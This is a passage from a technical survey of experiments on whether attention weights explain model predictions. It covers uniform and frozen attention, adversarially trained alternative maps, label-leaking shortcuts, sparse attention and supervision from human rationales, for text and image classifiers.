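Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained Jain and Wallace's BiLSTM on six two-class datasets with every attention weight fixed at 1/T, where T is the number of tokens, so the final layer received a plain average of the hidden states. They scored the models by F1 on the positive class, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) and recall (the share of positive examples the model finds).

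| Dataset | Learned attention | Uniform attention | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 |
| Anemia (acute or chronic, from discharge summaries) | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 |
| AG News (world or business) | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 |

The smaller differences are hard to tell from noise. When Wiegreffe and Pinter reran the learned-attention models, the scores differed by up to 0.022 from those Jain and Wallace reported for the same setup. Only the Diabetes and Anemia differences are clearly larger than that gap. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both news datasets from their later tests and kept SST as a borderline case.

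Text length probably explains much of the pattern. Under uniform attention, each token in a Diabetes summary of average length gets 0.05% of the weight, so a single decisive phrase barely affects the average. In an SST sentence of average length, each word gets about 5%.

The task in all six datasets is to assign one label to each text. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019), the defence of attention by Vashishth and colleagues that Chaszczewicz recounts, applied the same test to more kinds of task. When the input was a single text, training with uniform attention lowered performance by only 0.1% on average, relative to learned attention. The average drop was 49.5% in tasks that involve a pair of texts and 51.2% in text generation.

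Losses that large make sense given what attention does in those tasks. With uniform weights, Bahdanau and colleagues' translation system would compute the same average for every word of the translation, bringing back the fixed-length summary that attention was meant to replace. In question answering, the relevant part of the passage depends on the question, but uniform weights are the same for every question. The claim that models can do without learned attention therefore holds mainly for classifying single texts, the kind of task that dominated the 2019 dispute.

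*Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* also shows how much retraining helps. When models used uniform or random weights in both training and testing, accuracy fell by an average of about 0.5 and 0.9, respectively. Shuffling a trained model's learned weights lowered it by about 4.2. These averages presumably describe single-text tasks, since the losses on other tasks were much larger. A model can therefore depend on its learned weights more than the task requires.

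### Eight random seeds

How strongly a rival attention map counts against attention as an explanation depends on how much the maps vary when nobody is trying to change them. To measure this variation, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the ordinary BiLSTM from eight random seeds, which set the starting values of its parameters. They then computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence between these models' attention maps and the original model's map for the same text.

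On SST, the attention maps stayed close to the original whatever the seed. On Diabetes, the maps for summaries of patients without the diagnosis were fairly arbitrary. Jain and Wallace had found alternative maps far from the original for these summaries, but that result is less impressive because ordinary retraining with a new seed also changes the attention a lot.

The same result can also support a sceptical view, because someone who trains this model twice may get two quite different heatmaps for one discharge summary. Both heatmaps could still be faithful, each to its own model, but neither could be read as a general account of which words in the summary rule out diabetes. Such an account would be surprising anyway, since a negative diagnosis rests largely on the absence of evidence, and the attention weights must still be assigned to words that are present.

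On SST, training produces much the same attention pattern each time, even though that pattern adds only 0.009 to the F1 score, so a pattern's stability isn't evidence that the model needed it.

### Borrowed weights in a word-by-word network

Uniform attention tests whether a BiLSTM can do without learned weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also asked whether those weights are any use outside the model that produced them. They reused Jain and Wallace's averaging model, a word-by-word network with no recurrent encoder, but supplied the weights from outside. For a text with word embeddings x₁, …, x_T, the network computes

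ŷ = σ(θ · Σₜ αₜ tanh(Wxₜ + b))

Training adjusts W, b and θ but keeps the supplied attention weights αₜ fixed. Each text has its own attention weights, which the network uses in both training and testing. If weights taken from the BiLSTM help this network, they must contain useful information about the words or the label.

The pair compared the word-by-word network's F1 scores with three sources of weights: uniform weights, weights from the trained BiLSTM, and weights the network learned itself, as in Jain and Wallace's work.

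| Weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the word-by-word network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Borrowed from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |

The order is the same on all four datasets. On Diabetes, borrowed weights close 94% of the gap between the unweighted network and the full BiLSTM with learned attention (0.775). On IMDb, the guided network scores slightly higher than the BiLSTM, at 0.905 against 0.902. It also beats the BiLSTM with uniform attention on every dataset, although the margin on SST is only 0.002. Wiegreffe and Pinter infer that on these datasets the attention weights matter more than the recurrent encoder, and that they capture something about each word's importance that does not depend on the model. In support, they also report that weights from models trained to attend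 differently mostly led to much lower scores when used as guides.

The two models' scores with uniform weights help explain why Diabetes benefits most. On that dataset, the word-by-word network scores 0.404 and the BiLSTM 0.706. The BiLSTM's recurrent encoder spreads the evidence from one decisive phrase over many hidden states, so that evidence makes up more of the average. The word-by-word network instead depends on the weights to pick out the phrase.

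### Weights that give away the label

Attention weights can be useful without identifying important words. The BiLSTM computes its weights from hidden states that contain context, so those states may already encode a prediction about the whole text. Suppose the model attends to commas in reviews it classifies as negative and to full stops in reviews it classifies as positive. Neither mark indicates an opinion of the film. But a word-by-word network trained with these weights would learn to associate a weighted average dominated by commas with a negative label, and its F1 score would rise.

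Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, call such codes combinatorial shortcuts. In their extreme example, an attention layer highlights the first word of every positive text and the last word of every negative one. Later layers can then classify the text from the highlighted word's position alone.

To show that training produces such codes, they restricted a model's attention on IMDb reviews to nine tokens: the review's first five words and the letters A, B, C and D, which they added to every review. The attention layer's query still encoded the whole review. Because every review had the same four letters, the letters carried no information about sentiment, and a model that attended to informative words should have ignored them.

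With simple summing after the attention layer, the model gave 68.3% of its attention to the four letters in positive reviews and 93.5% in negative ones. Nearly all of this attention went to A in positive reviews and to B, C and D in negative ones. With a recurrent convolutional network in place of the sum, the letters received 17.0% and 85.2%, and A again marked the positive reviews. These figures are averages over ten runs, measured on the training data. Bai and colleagues suggest that the letters kept the same roles across runs because the word embedding of A happens to be slightly closer to "good" than to "bad", while the other three are closer to "bad".

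The experiment encourages a shortcut because the first five words of a review often reveal little about its verdict, leaving the model few legitimate ways to predict it. A BiLSTM that can attend to every word gains less from encoding the verdict in its attention weights, and Bai and colleagues did not examine the guide test. They do show that summing the weighted vectors doesn't prevent a leak, which is relevant because the word-by-word network sums them too.

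A second experiment, by Bai and colleagues, is closer to the problem. It used L2X, a method that trains one network to select a few words from a text and another to reproduce a black-box model's output from those words. They tested the selection by giving the ten chosen words to the black-box model, which had not been trained with the selector. On IMDb, the model reproduced its original output for 89.2% of reviews. When the selector also received the black-box model's output as an input, agreement fell to 48.8%, about the rate of a coin toss. The selector then often chose uninformative words such as "and", which could signal the output to the network trained with it but not to the original model. The guide test also judges weights using a network that was trained with them.

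Bai and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to train the later layers with completely random weights, freeze them, and only then train the attention layer. Random weights can't signal the label, so the later layers never learn a code. The second gives each training text a multiplier

w = P(y) / P(y | m)

where y is the label and m the set of attention weights. If half of all texts are positive and a certain pattern of weights accompanies positive labels 95% of the time, the positive texts with that pattern count 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53 times, and the few negative ones count 0.5/0.05, or 10 times. After this adjustment, the pattern alone no longer predicts the label.

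Both remedies reduced the attention to the added letters in most cases. With summing, random pretraining cut it to 6.9% in positive reviews and 20.6% in negative ones, while the multiplier cut it to 6.5% and 6.7%. In the L2X test on IMDb, agreement rose from 48.8% to 97.1% with random pretraining and 94.3% with the multiplier. Random pretraining did badly on images of handwritten digits, where agreement dropped from 94.9% to 66.3%. Bai and colleagues think a few random pixels show too little of a picture for the later layers to learn from, whereas a few random words often reveal a review's sentiment.

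A guide test could use the first remedy by training the word-by-word network on random weights, freezing it, and then checking whether the BiLSTM's weights still improve its predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter did not run this control, but one of their results limits how much a leak could explain. The word-by-word network computes its self-learned weights from each word separately, without context, so those weights can't encode a prediction based on the whole text. Yet they produce about 85% of the gain from the BiLSTM's weights on Diabetes, 81% on Anemia, 60% on IMDb and 42% on SST. Choosing the right words is therefore enough to get most of the benefit on the two medical datasets. The rest may come from a leak or from context that helps identify important words, and the scores can't distinguish between the two.

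### Borrowed attention in vision transformers

More recently, researchers have run a similar experiment on images for a different purpose. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers* (Li, 2024) took only the attention maps from a pre-trained transformer, the teacher, and had a student learn everything else from scratch. The student either copied the maps directly or learned to reproduce them. It performed about as well as a model given all the teacher's parameters, but did worse when the test images differed in kind from the training images.

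Whether transferred attention helps a student depends on the teacher. *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers* (2026) tested 20 teachers from 11 families on ImageNet. Attention from seven families made students more accurate than a baseline student trained without it, by as much as 13.9%. Attention from the other four lowered accuracy, by as much as 5.1% in a case where the student copied the teacher's attention maps. The same families helped or harmed across model sizes, random seeds and both methods of transfer.

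These failures show a limit of the guide test as a measure of explanation. A map that harms the student may still accurately describe which patches its teacher uses, because the teacher's value vectors and later layers developed together with the map, while the student has to learn different ones. Weights that are faithful in the teacher can therefore fail in the student. A leak can also let unfaithful weights succeed.

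### Frozen queries and keys are not fixed attention

In a transformer, "frozen attention" can refer to several different experiments. Dropping the layer index, the score that token i gives token j is

(W_Q hᵢ) · (W_K hⱼ) / √d

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the tokens' current vectors and W_Q and W_K are matrices that turn them into a query and a key. An experimenter who freezes W_Q and W_K at their random starting values does not freeze the score. It still differs from text to text because the token vectors differ. It can also change during training, because the embeddings, value matrices and feedforward networks all affect the token vectors and can learn to produce ones that the random matrices turn into useful scores.

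Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, tested two designs. Their Frozen-QK model keeps W_Q and W_K fixed at random values. Their stricter MixiT model replaces the whole attention map with a fixed random matrix that is the same for every input. The matrix's rows sum to 1 but may contain negative entries, so MixiT mixes tokens without taking a weighted average in the usual sense. Everything else in both models remains trainable.

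| Task | Standard | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (give the value paired with a key, up to 30 pairs) | 100% | 97.01% | 11.24% |
| k-hop (repeatedly find the current token's last occurrence and move to the next token) | 99.99% | 96.73% | 48.58% |
| Addition of ten-digit numbers | 98.58% | 100% | 100% |
| Modular addition | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Balanced brackets | 95.80% | 97.38% | 96.17% |
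| Memorising random pairs | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Yelp review sentiment | 90.55% | 90.86% | 92.56% |
| Wikitext (log perplexity, lower is better) | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Fineweb-edu (log perplexity, lower is better) | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |

The Yelp result agrees with the findings on BiLSTMs. MixiT scores highest even though its mixing pattern doesn't depend on the text, so the task does not need learned attention. MixiT's score collapses on retrieval, which does need learned attention because the position of the answer changes with every example.

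Frozen-QK solves retrieval almost perfectly because its attention can still vary with the input. Dong and colleagues found that it had formed an induction head, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and retrieves what came next. In their example, a head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it, and a head in the second layer uses this to find the correct value. The attention map highlights the answer even though the query and key matrices are untrained, so this model is not evidence that attention maps are arbitrary.

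Dong and colleagues call Frozen-QK competitive at language modelling, but the log scale makes its gap from the standard model look smaller than it is. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. Assuming natural logarithms, Frozen-QK's perplexity is 34% higher than the standard model's on Wikitext and 12% higher on Fineweb-edu. MixiT's is 2.6 times as high as the standard model's on Wikitext and 2.8 times as high on Fineweb-edu. Using frozen random matrices therefore raises perplexity much less than using an attention map that doesn't respond to the input.

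The memorisation results also differ when the model is small for the amount it has to store. The standard transformer still recalled every pair, while Frozen-QK recalled 69% and MixiT 67%. Learned query and key matrices clearly helped, but the small gap between Frozen-QK and MixiT suggests that input-dependent attention added little unless the model could also train it directly.

Smithline and Mascioli (2026), in *Sparsity Moves Computation*, froze the entire attention component at random initialisation in one-layer transformers. With an ordinary feedforward network, the models reached 100% on adding 7 to a three-digit number, 100% on addition modulo 113, and 98.3% on counting how often each token occurs in a sequence. When Smithline and Mascioli instead removed attention from normally trained models, accuracy on the same tasks fell to 32.3%, 0.88% (exactly chance) and 19.2%.

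The frozen-attention models still use random attention to carry information from one position to another, since a feedforward network processes each position separately. The paper therefore overstates the result when it describes them as solving the addition and counting tasks with the feedforward network alone. Without any attention, no model could add two numbers at different positions. Modular addition requires mixing tokens, but the experiment shows that these small tasks don't require learning how to mix them. As in Frozen-QK, trainable embeddings can also adapt to the random queries and keys, so the attention pattern isn't fully fixed.

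### One map for every text

Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025), in *Deconstructing Attention*, tried a design between these two. They computed queries and keys from a fixed sequence of random embeddings or from one fixed piece of text, and computed only the values from the actual input. Training could shape the attention map, but the map was the same for every input. They tested this in language models with about 500 million parameters, first in all layers and then in every other layer.

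When every layer used one attention map for all inputs, average accuracy on seven language-understanding tasks fell from 51.9% to 50.0% (fixed text) or 48.0% (random embeddings). Xue and colleagues point out that both models retain more than 92% of the standard model's accuracy. But random guessing scores 39.9%, so a model that had learned nothing would retain 77%. The two models keep about 84% and 68% of the standard model's advantage over random guessing.

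The loss was larger on other tests. On LAMBADA, where the model must predict the last word of a passage, accuracy dropped from 22.9% to 1.4% and 1.3% in the two models with fixed attention maps. Their Wikitext perplexity roughly doubled, from 38.1 to 79.1 and 84.8. A third variant computed queries and keys from the input's own embeddings, before any context had been mixed in. It reached 3.3% on LAMBADA, better than the fixed maps but far below the standard model.

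When Xue and colleagues kept ordinary attention in every second layer, most of these losses disappeared. The fixed-text hybrid scored 52.6% on the seven tasks and 20.3% on LAMBADA, and the random-embedding hybrid scored 49.8% and 22.0%. Their Wikitext perplexities, 38.5 and 39.3, were close to the standard model's. The layers with fixed maps still contributed, since removing them from the trained hybrids left accuracy near chance. However, the hybrids were not retrained after the removal, so part of the drop in accuracy may come from the remaining layers receiving inputs unlike those in training.

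In such a hybrid, half of the heatmaps would be the same for every text, so a reader couldn't use them to explain why the model made one prediction and not another. The layers that produced them would still contribute to every prediction, through value vectors that vary with the text.

### Choosing which heads to fix

Random or uniform patterns are a severe test, since a head may need a particular pattern without needing it to vary from text to text. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) looked for such heads in ordinary language models. Halfway through training, they measured how much each head's attention map varied across a set of texts. They then replaced the maps of the least variable heads with their averages and continued training, still taking the value vectors from the current text.

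In a model with 124 million parameters and 144 heads, fixing 36 heads raised perplexity by 0.77%, and fixing half of the heads raised it by 2.49%. In a model with a billion parameters, the increases were 0.51% and 2.03%. Choosing the heads at random nearly doubled the increase at 36 heads, even with the same number fixed in each layer, so low variability does identify heads that don't need attention that responds to the input. Averaged patterns also worked better than random ones, so those heads had learned something useful, though it was mostly a preference for certain positions and distances.

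Fixing a quarter of the heads 25 to 60% of the way through training worsened performance by 0.66% to 0.72%, but fixing them after training worsened it by 8.17%. The replacement was the same kind each time, so the difference comes from whether the rest of the model had time to adapt. A finished model can thus depend heavily on attention patterns that it could easily have done without after more training. A successful retraining therefore doesn't show that the original model ignored its attention weights, and the gap between these figures roughly indicates how wrong that conclusion would be.

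Li and colleagues also compared fixing heads with removing them. For the same 72 low-variability heads and the same amount of training data, removing the heads raised perplexity by 3.03% and fixing them raised it by 2.50%, so heads with constant maps still pass on useful content. After further training on a recall task with eight key-value pairs, a model with fixed heads reached 54.4% accuracy on 64 pairs, compared with less than 30% for the ordinary model.

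The variability score is a useful first filter for reading heatmaps, since a head that attends in nearly the same way to every text can't explain what is special about one of them. But a low score can be misleading, because the fixed heads tended to spread their attention widely, and small weights have small variances even when they change a lot in proportion to their size. A high score can mislead too, because a map may vary with the text and still highlight tokens that contribute little.

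### Needing the weights and ranking the inputs

Retraining can show that a task needs learned attention without showing that the largest weights mark the most important inputs. For example, a head that reads 20 tokens might give 0.90 of its attention to a separator whose value vector has length 0.02, 0.05 to a noun whose value vector has length 1, and the remaining 0.05 to 18 irrelevant tokens. The noun's term in the weighted sum has length 0.05 and the separator's has length 0.018, so the noun contributes almost three times as much with an eighteenth of the weight.

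Uniform attention would also give the noun a weight of 0.05, but it would raise the combined weight of the irrelevant tokens from 0.05 to 0.90 and obscure the noun's contribution. A model that relied on this head would do badly with uniform weights, and an experimenter would correctly conclude that it needed the learned ones. However, it needs them to keep the weight on irrelevant tokens low, whereas a heatmap of them would highlight the separator.

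In the 2019 experiments, attention weights that improved performance more did not always agree more closely with gradients on how to rank the words. The BiLSTM gained most from learning its attention weights on Diabetes, yet Jain and Wallace found only a moderate correlation between those weights and gradients, 0.38 for positive predictions. On SST, the averaging model gained just 0.005 in F1 from learning its own weights, but the correlation was 0.69, though part of that figure comes from the gradient measure itself.

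## Training attention towards a chosen pattern

Instead of fixing the attention weights in advance, an experimenter can leave them trainable and add a term to the loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × map loss

The map loss is low when the attention map has a desired property, and λ sets how much that property counts relative to the task. The property might be distance from another model's map, sparsity (zero or near-zero weight on most tokens), or agreement with the words or image regions that people mark as relevant.

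A network can satisfy such a loss without changing which inputs it relies on, so a changed heatmap does not show that the model's reliance has changed. Suppose a model gives "brilliant" a weight of 0.9 and "and" a weight of 0.1, and their value vectors are the single numbers 1 and 0. The output is 0.9. If training swaps the two weights, a recurrent encoder can swap the values too, by carrying the information from "brilliant" to the position of "and". The output is still 0.9, and deleting "brilliant" would change it as much as before, but the heatmap now highlights "and".

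### A trained adversary

To meet their own objection to Jain and Wallace's search, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a model to produce the alternative attention maps itself. For each text, the original BiLSTM supplies a prediction ŷ_b and an attention map α_b. A second model, the adversary, learns to minimise

TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

With two classes, TVD (total variation distance) is the difference between the two models' predicted probabilities. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ α_a log(α_a/α_b), which becomes large when the adversary attends to tokens that the original model nearly ignored. Because the KL term has a minus sign, the loss falls as the adversary's attention moves further from the original model's. The true labels don't appear in the formula, so the adversary learns only to imitate the original model's predictions while attending differently.

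The useful values of λ are small because KL can be much larger than TVD. If the adversary moves all its attention to a token whose original weight was 0.0001, KL is about 9.2. With λ = 0.001, that lowers the loss by 0.0092, which offsets a change of just under one percentage point in the predicted probability.

This is a stricter test than Jain and Wallace's because their search could choose new attention weights for each text separately. The adversary has to compute all its maps with one set of parameters, including those for test texts it never saw in training. It can put all its attention on "was" in one review only if its attention layer has learned a rule that also works in thousands of others. In one IMDb example, the text-by-text search put all the attention on one arbitrary token, while the adversary still gave several tokens more than 0.1 each. Both kept the original model's confident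 positive prediction, with scores above 0.998.

Even so, Wiegreffe and Pinter found adversaries on all four datasets. Adversaries at an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.41 to 0.51, out of a maximum of about 0.69, had F1 scores at most 0.008 below the original models', and their predicted probabilities differed from the originals' by 0.014 to 0.036 on average.

Increasing the distance further lowered F1 on the medical datasets. On Diabetes, F1 fell from 0.775 at a distance of 0.409 to 0.690 at 0.646. On Anemia, it fell from 0.938 at 0.576 to 0.895 at 0.666. The sentiment models were easier to manipulate. The IMDb adversary still scored 0.905 at a distance of 0.615. On SST, raising λ from 0.00052 to 0.000525 increased the distance from 0.150 to 0.514 without changing the average difference in predictions.

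Wiegreffe and Pinter plot the difference in predictions against the distance between attention maps. They suggest that a convex curve, where maps can be far apart with little difference in predictions, supports the claim that attention is not explanation, and that a concave curve counts against it. They acknowledge that most of their curves are convex. The clearest exception is the set of positive Diabetes cases, where Jain and Wallace also found that shuffling the weights changed the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter's dispute with Jain and Wallace here is about degree, since the text-by-text search reached large distances with a much smaller difference in predictions than any trained model did.

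Unlike the search, which had to use the original hidden states, the adversary trains its own encoder and can move information to wherever its attention falls. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, compared the two situations using the same loss. When they kept the original BiLSTM's parameters and optimised only for a distant map, accuracy on IMDb fell from 90% to 76%. When they trained a new model to the same distance of 0.67, accuracy stayed at 90%. They infer that the new model probably redistributes information among its hidden states, as in the example of "brilliant" and "and".

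### The adversary's weights as guides

Wiegreffe and Pinter ran the guide test with the λ = 0.001 adversaries. The test supplies attention weights to a separately trained word-by-word network. If the adversary's attention were as informative about words as ordinary attention, the network should do as well with either set of weights.

| Dataset | Distance from original map | Adversary's own F1 | Guide F1, ordinary weights | Guide F1, adversary's weights |
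|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.646 | 0.690 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.576 | 0.938 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.623 | 0.815 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb | 0.615 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The sentiment datasets give the cleanest comparison because their adversaries still classified about as well as the original models. But the adversaries' weights were worse guides than uniform weights, which scored 0.812 on SST and 0.863 on IMDb. On SST, a network that labelled every sentence positive would score about 0.67, more than the network guided by the adversary. The Diabetes result is harder to interpret because that adversary had already lost accuracy. The λ = 0.0002 adversary, which matched the original's F1, would have been a fairer guide, but Wiegreffe and Pinter report guide scores only for λ = 0.001.

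The adversary can classify reviews with these weights and the word-by-word network can't, most likely because the adversary's encoder has moved information about sentiment to the positions it attends to. The adversary presumably still relies on words like "brilliant", although Wiegreffe and Pinter did not test this by deleting words from its inputs. They conclude that ordinary attention learns something meaningful about the relation between words and labels that an adversary can't easily imitate, and the guide scores support this for these datasets. The scores also show that an accurate model's heatmap may not point to informative words, since the IMDb adversary is as accurate as the original but its weights are much poorer guides. Pruthi and colleagues likewise found in 2019 that attention can be trained to give little weight to inputs the model still relies on.

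Anemia is the exception, with guide scores of 0.932 and 0.931. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that most Anemia cases are positive and that positive cases in such datasets tend to contain a few telltale tokens, which makes useful attention hard to replace. At λ = 0.001, the Anemia adversary also stayed closer to the original than the others. But its distance of 0.576 isn't far below IMDb's 0.615, so distance alone is a weak explanation.

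The Anemia scores also had less room to fall. Uniform weights had already reached an F1 of 0.873, and calling every patient positive gives about 0.78, compared with 0.33 on Diabetes. But the adversary's weights beat the uniform ones by as much as ordinary weights do, so they must carry useful information. If a discharge summary mentions the diagnosis several times, two maps could highlight different mentions and both be good guides. The adversary's weights might also reveal the label, as Bai and colleagues' shortcuts do. In either case, two very different maps can be equally useful, so a good guide score does not identify one map as the right explanation.

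### Sparse attention

Softmax gives every token some weight, which makes long heatmaps hard to read. Sparse attention can set weights to exactly zero. One method, sparsemax, chooses the non-negative weights summing to 1 that are closest to the raw scores. For scores of 1.0, 0.6 and −0.2, softmax gives about 0.51, 0.34 and 0.15, while sparsemax gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Sparsegen generalises sparsemax by adding a parameter, λ, that controls sparsity. In its simplest form, it divides the scores by 1 − λ before applying sparsemax, so λ = 0.6 would put all the weight on the first token in this example.

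The zeros in a sparse attention map apply to hidden states, not to words, so a map with three highlighted words may not be a simpler explanation than one with 179 shades of colour. Meister and colleagues tested whether sparsity on the hidden states leads to a small set of influential words, using BiLSTMs and small transformers with two layers of one head each. The table gives the mean Kendall's τ between attention and three importance measures, first with softmax and then with sparsemax.

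| Model and dataset | Gradient, words | Leave-one-out, words | Gradient, hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, IMDb | 0.36 → 0.31 | 0.31 → 0.25 | 0.77 → 0.98 |
| BiLSTM, 20 Newsgroups | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.17 → 0.23 | 0.78 → 0.98 |
| BiLSTM, SST | 0.25 → 0.45 | 0.35 → 0.34 | 0.80 → 0.97 |
| Transformer, IMDb | 0.67 → 0.44 | 0.20 → 0.21 | 0.76 → 0.92 |
| Transformer, 20 Newsgroups | 0.54 → 0.47 | 0.05 → 0.14 | 0.62 → 0.76 |
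| Transformer, SST | 0.72 → 0.67 | 0.33 → 0.30 | 0.89 → 0.88 |

In the BiLSTMs, sparse attention ranks the hidden states by importance almost perfectly. This is partly automatic, because a hidden state with zero weight contributes nothing to the average and so has zero importance. Sparsity also changed the attention map substantially, but the map's correlation with the importance of the words themselves rose in five of the twelve comparisons and fell in seven.

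Meister and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that sparsity may make attention less faithful. Their main evidence is that the correlation between attention and word importance fell on IMDb as they increased the sparsity of sparsegen. Results on the other datasets were mixed, so it is doubtful that the conclusion holds generally. The researchers also argue that importance spreads over more words as attention becomes sparser, but the negative correlations they report between sparsity and spread would mean the opposite.

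Their measurement of how many words influence each hidden state is more persuasive. On a scale where 0 means a single word has all the influence and 1 means all words have equal influence, the BiLSTM on IMDb scored 0.71 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax. So even when attention in that model highlights a single word, the hidden state at that word's position draws on much of the review. The small transformers' scores fell only slightly with sparsemax, to between 0.46 and 0.72. Meister and colleagues also mention a contrary result by Treviso and Martins (2020), who found that sparsity made their own measure of explanation more useful.

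An experimenter can also encourage sparsity by penalizing the entropy of the attention weights, which is highest when attention is uniform. Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, applied this penalty to BiLSTMs and compared the attention maps with words that human annotators had highlighted. A light penalty improved the agreement, but a heavier one narrowed the map too far. For a pair of sentences about two children on a rug, attention settled on "with" in one sentence and "rug" in the other. The model's F-score across the dataset also fell, from 0.815 to around 0.793. They measured plausibility and accuracy but not faithfulness, so we can't tell from their results whether the remaining words had more influence on the model's output.

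### Attention that withstands perturbation

Kitada and Iyatomi (2021), in *Attention Meets Perturbations*, imposed a different constraint by training BiLSTMs to classify correctly even when someone alters the attention scores. This is adversarial training in the usual sense and has a different purpose from Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary. At each training step, they computed which small change to the scores would increase the loss most, applied it, and trained the model on both the original and the altered scores. In their preferred version, the change also depends on the differences between the words' scores, which they expect to make the attention map clearer.

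The correlation between attention and gradient importance rose on all ten tasks. On SST, it rose from 0.652 to 0.876, and F1 rose from 79.3% to 82.2%. On the second bAbI task, the correlation rose from 0.459 to 0.710, and accuracy rose from 45.1% to 85.4%. Kitada and Iyatomi used Pearson's correlation, which depends more on the few large weights than Kendall's τ does, so these correlations aren't comparable with Jain and Wallace's.

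Random noise raised F1 on SST almost as much as adversarial training did, to 81.9%, but lowered the correlation to 0.531. Making attention robust can therefore improve the predictions without bringing the attention map closer to the gradients. Kitada and Iyatomi suggest that noise smooths the gradients. If so, training changes the gradients as well as the map, and part of the gain in correlation from adversarial training could come from that change. They did not test the map by deleting the highlighted words, which would have been a more independent check.

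### Supervision from human rationales

The most direct way to get attention maps that people find convincing is to train attention on words that people have highlighted, known as rationales. The target is usually a mask with 1 for each highlighted word and 0 for the rest. Attention weights can't match such a mask exactly, because they must add up to 1. If an annotator marks five words, the weights on those words can average at most 0.2. The mask also doesn't show which of the five matters most, so training on it doesn't determine how they should rank.

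Nguyen and colleagues got no improvement from supervising the weights directly. They instead applied a sigmoid to each attention score before the softmax and compared the resulting values with the mask. The sigmoid allowed several words to have high values at once. This method brought the maps closer to the human annotations on all three datasets, and the models classified as well as before on two of them.

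Performance fell on e-SNLI, which adds human rationales to the sentence pairs of SNLI. Its instructions led annotators to leave out words that both sentences share. A model that compares the sentences may need those words, so matching the human rationales can conflict with doing the task. Nguyen and colleagues also found that more contextual encoding made the attention maps less plausible. In preliminary tests on models like BERT, they saw little hope of finding a single layer or head that gives plausible explanations.

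Making a transformer's attention agree more closely with human rationales doesn't reliably improve its predictions. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) added a rationale loss on the attention weights of four language models, including BERT and GPT-Neo, and tested them on six datasets. This supervision sometimes helped when the test topics differed from the training topics, especially with BERT, but the benefit varied by task and model.

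Kamp and colleagues also measured how well the human rationales alone supported each model's prediction. For one film review, the model was more confident in the positive label when given only "the greatest family-oriented" than when given the whole sentence. They did not find that rationales that better supported the prediction were more useful for training. This measure tests the annotators' choice of words, so a supervised attention map could still misrepresent what the model uses.

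*Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* did compare supervised maps with the model's reliance, and the result depended on the dataset. On MPQA, as described earlier, the maps became more convincing but ranked influential words poorly. On another corpus, GFBF, training on rationales also brought attention closer to the words that most affected the model's output. The paper's explanation is that the MPQA rationales are long and contain redundant words. A model trained to attend to a long phrase may base its prediction on one word, while the map also gives weight to the rest of the phrase. The paper suggests that short rationales, containing only the words needed to determine the sentiment, would be more helpful.

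Two studies of models that select parts of the input as their explanation found similar results. *REFER* (2023) trained models for both plausibility and faithfulness and found a slight inverse relation between the two when it varied their weights in the loss. *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (2021) trained models to pick out the relevant paragraphs of cases before the European Court of Human Rights. A model trained with a constraint on the selection was more faithful than one trained on approximate rationale labels. Even with the constraint, each paragraph's vector probably contained some information from the others, so the model may still have used paragraphs it didn't select.

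### Image masks and CAMAL

For images, a segmentation mask that outlines the object plays the role of a highlighted phrase. In *CAMAL*, Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers with such masks. They use "attention" to mean a Grad-CAM heatmap, not a set of attention weights. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps of a late layer, weights each one by how strongly the correct class's score responds to it, adds them up and keeps the positive part. It also works for networks with no attention layers, and three of the six networks in the study were convolutional.

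The added loss is

λ × (mean heat outside the mask − mean heat inside the mask)

The loss falls when heat moves onto the object, and also when it spreads to parts of the object that the heatmap had missed. Earlier methods mostly penalised heat outside the reference region, which does not train a model to cover the rest of the object. Hundal and colleagues tested the method on breast ultrasound scans, pets and flowers, with ten rounds of cross-validation for each of the 18 combinations of network and dataset.

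The paper compares CAMAL with ordinary training and with Prior, its own stand-in for earlier supervised approaches. Prior takes its reference regions from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and these regions were often fragmented or in the wrong place.

CAMAL's heatmaps overlapped the objects much more than those from ordinary training did. The overlap measure is the area shared by the hottest region and the mask, divided by the area covered by either. Across the 18 combinations, it ranged from 1.8% to 14.4% with ordinary training and from 33.9% to 80.8% with CAMAL. A hot region that lies entirely inside a cat but covers only a tenth of it scores 10%, so the low figures for ordinary training don't mean that the hottest regions were mainly on the background.

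To test faithfulness, Hundal and colleagues removed pixels from hottest to coldest and tracked the model's confidence. They also started from a black image and restored pixels in the same order. If the heatmap is faithful, confidence should fall quickly as pixels are removed and rise quickly as they are restored. They summarised each test by the area under the confidence curve.

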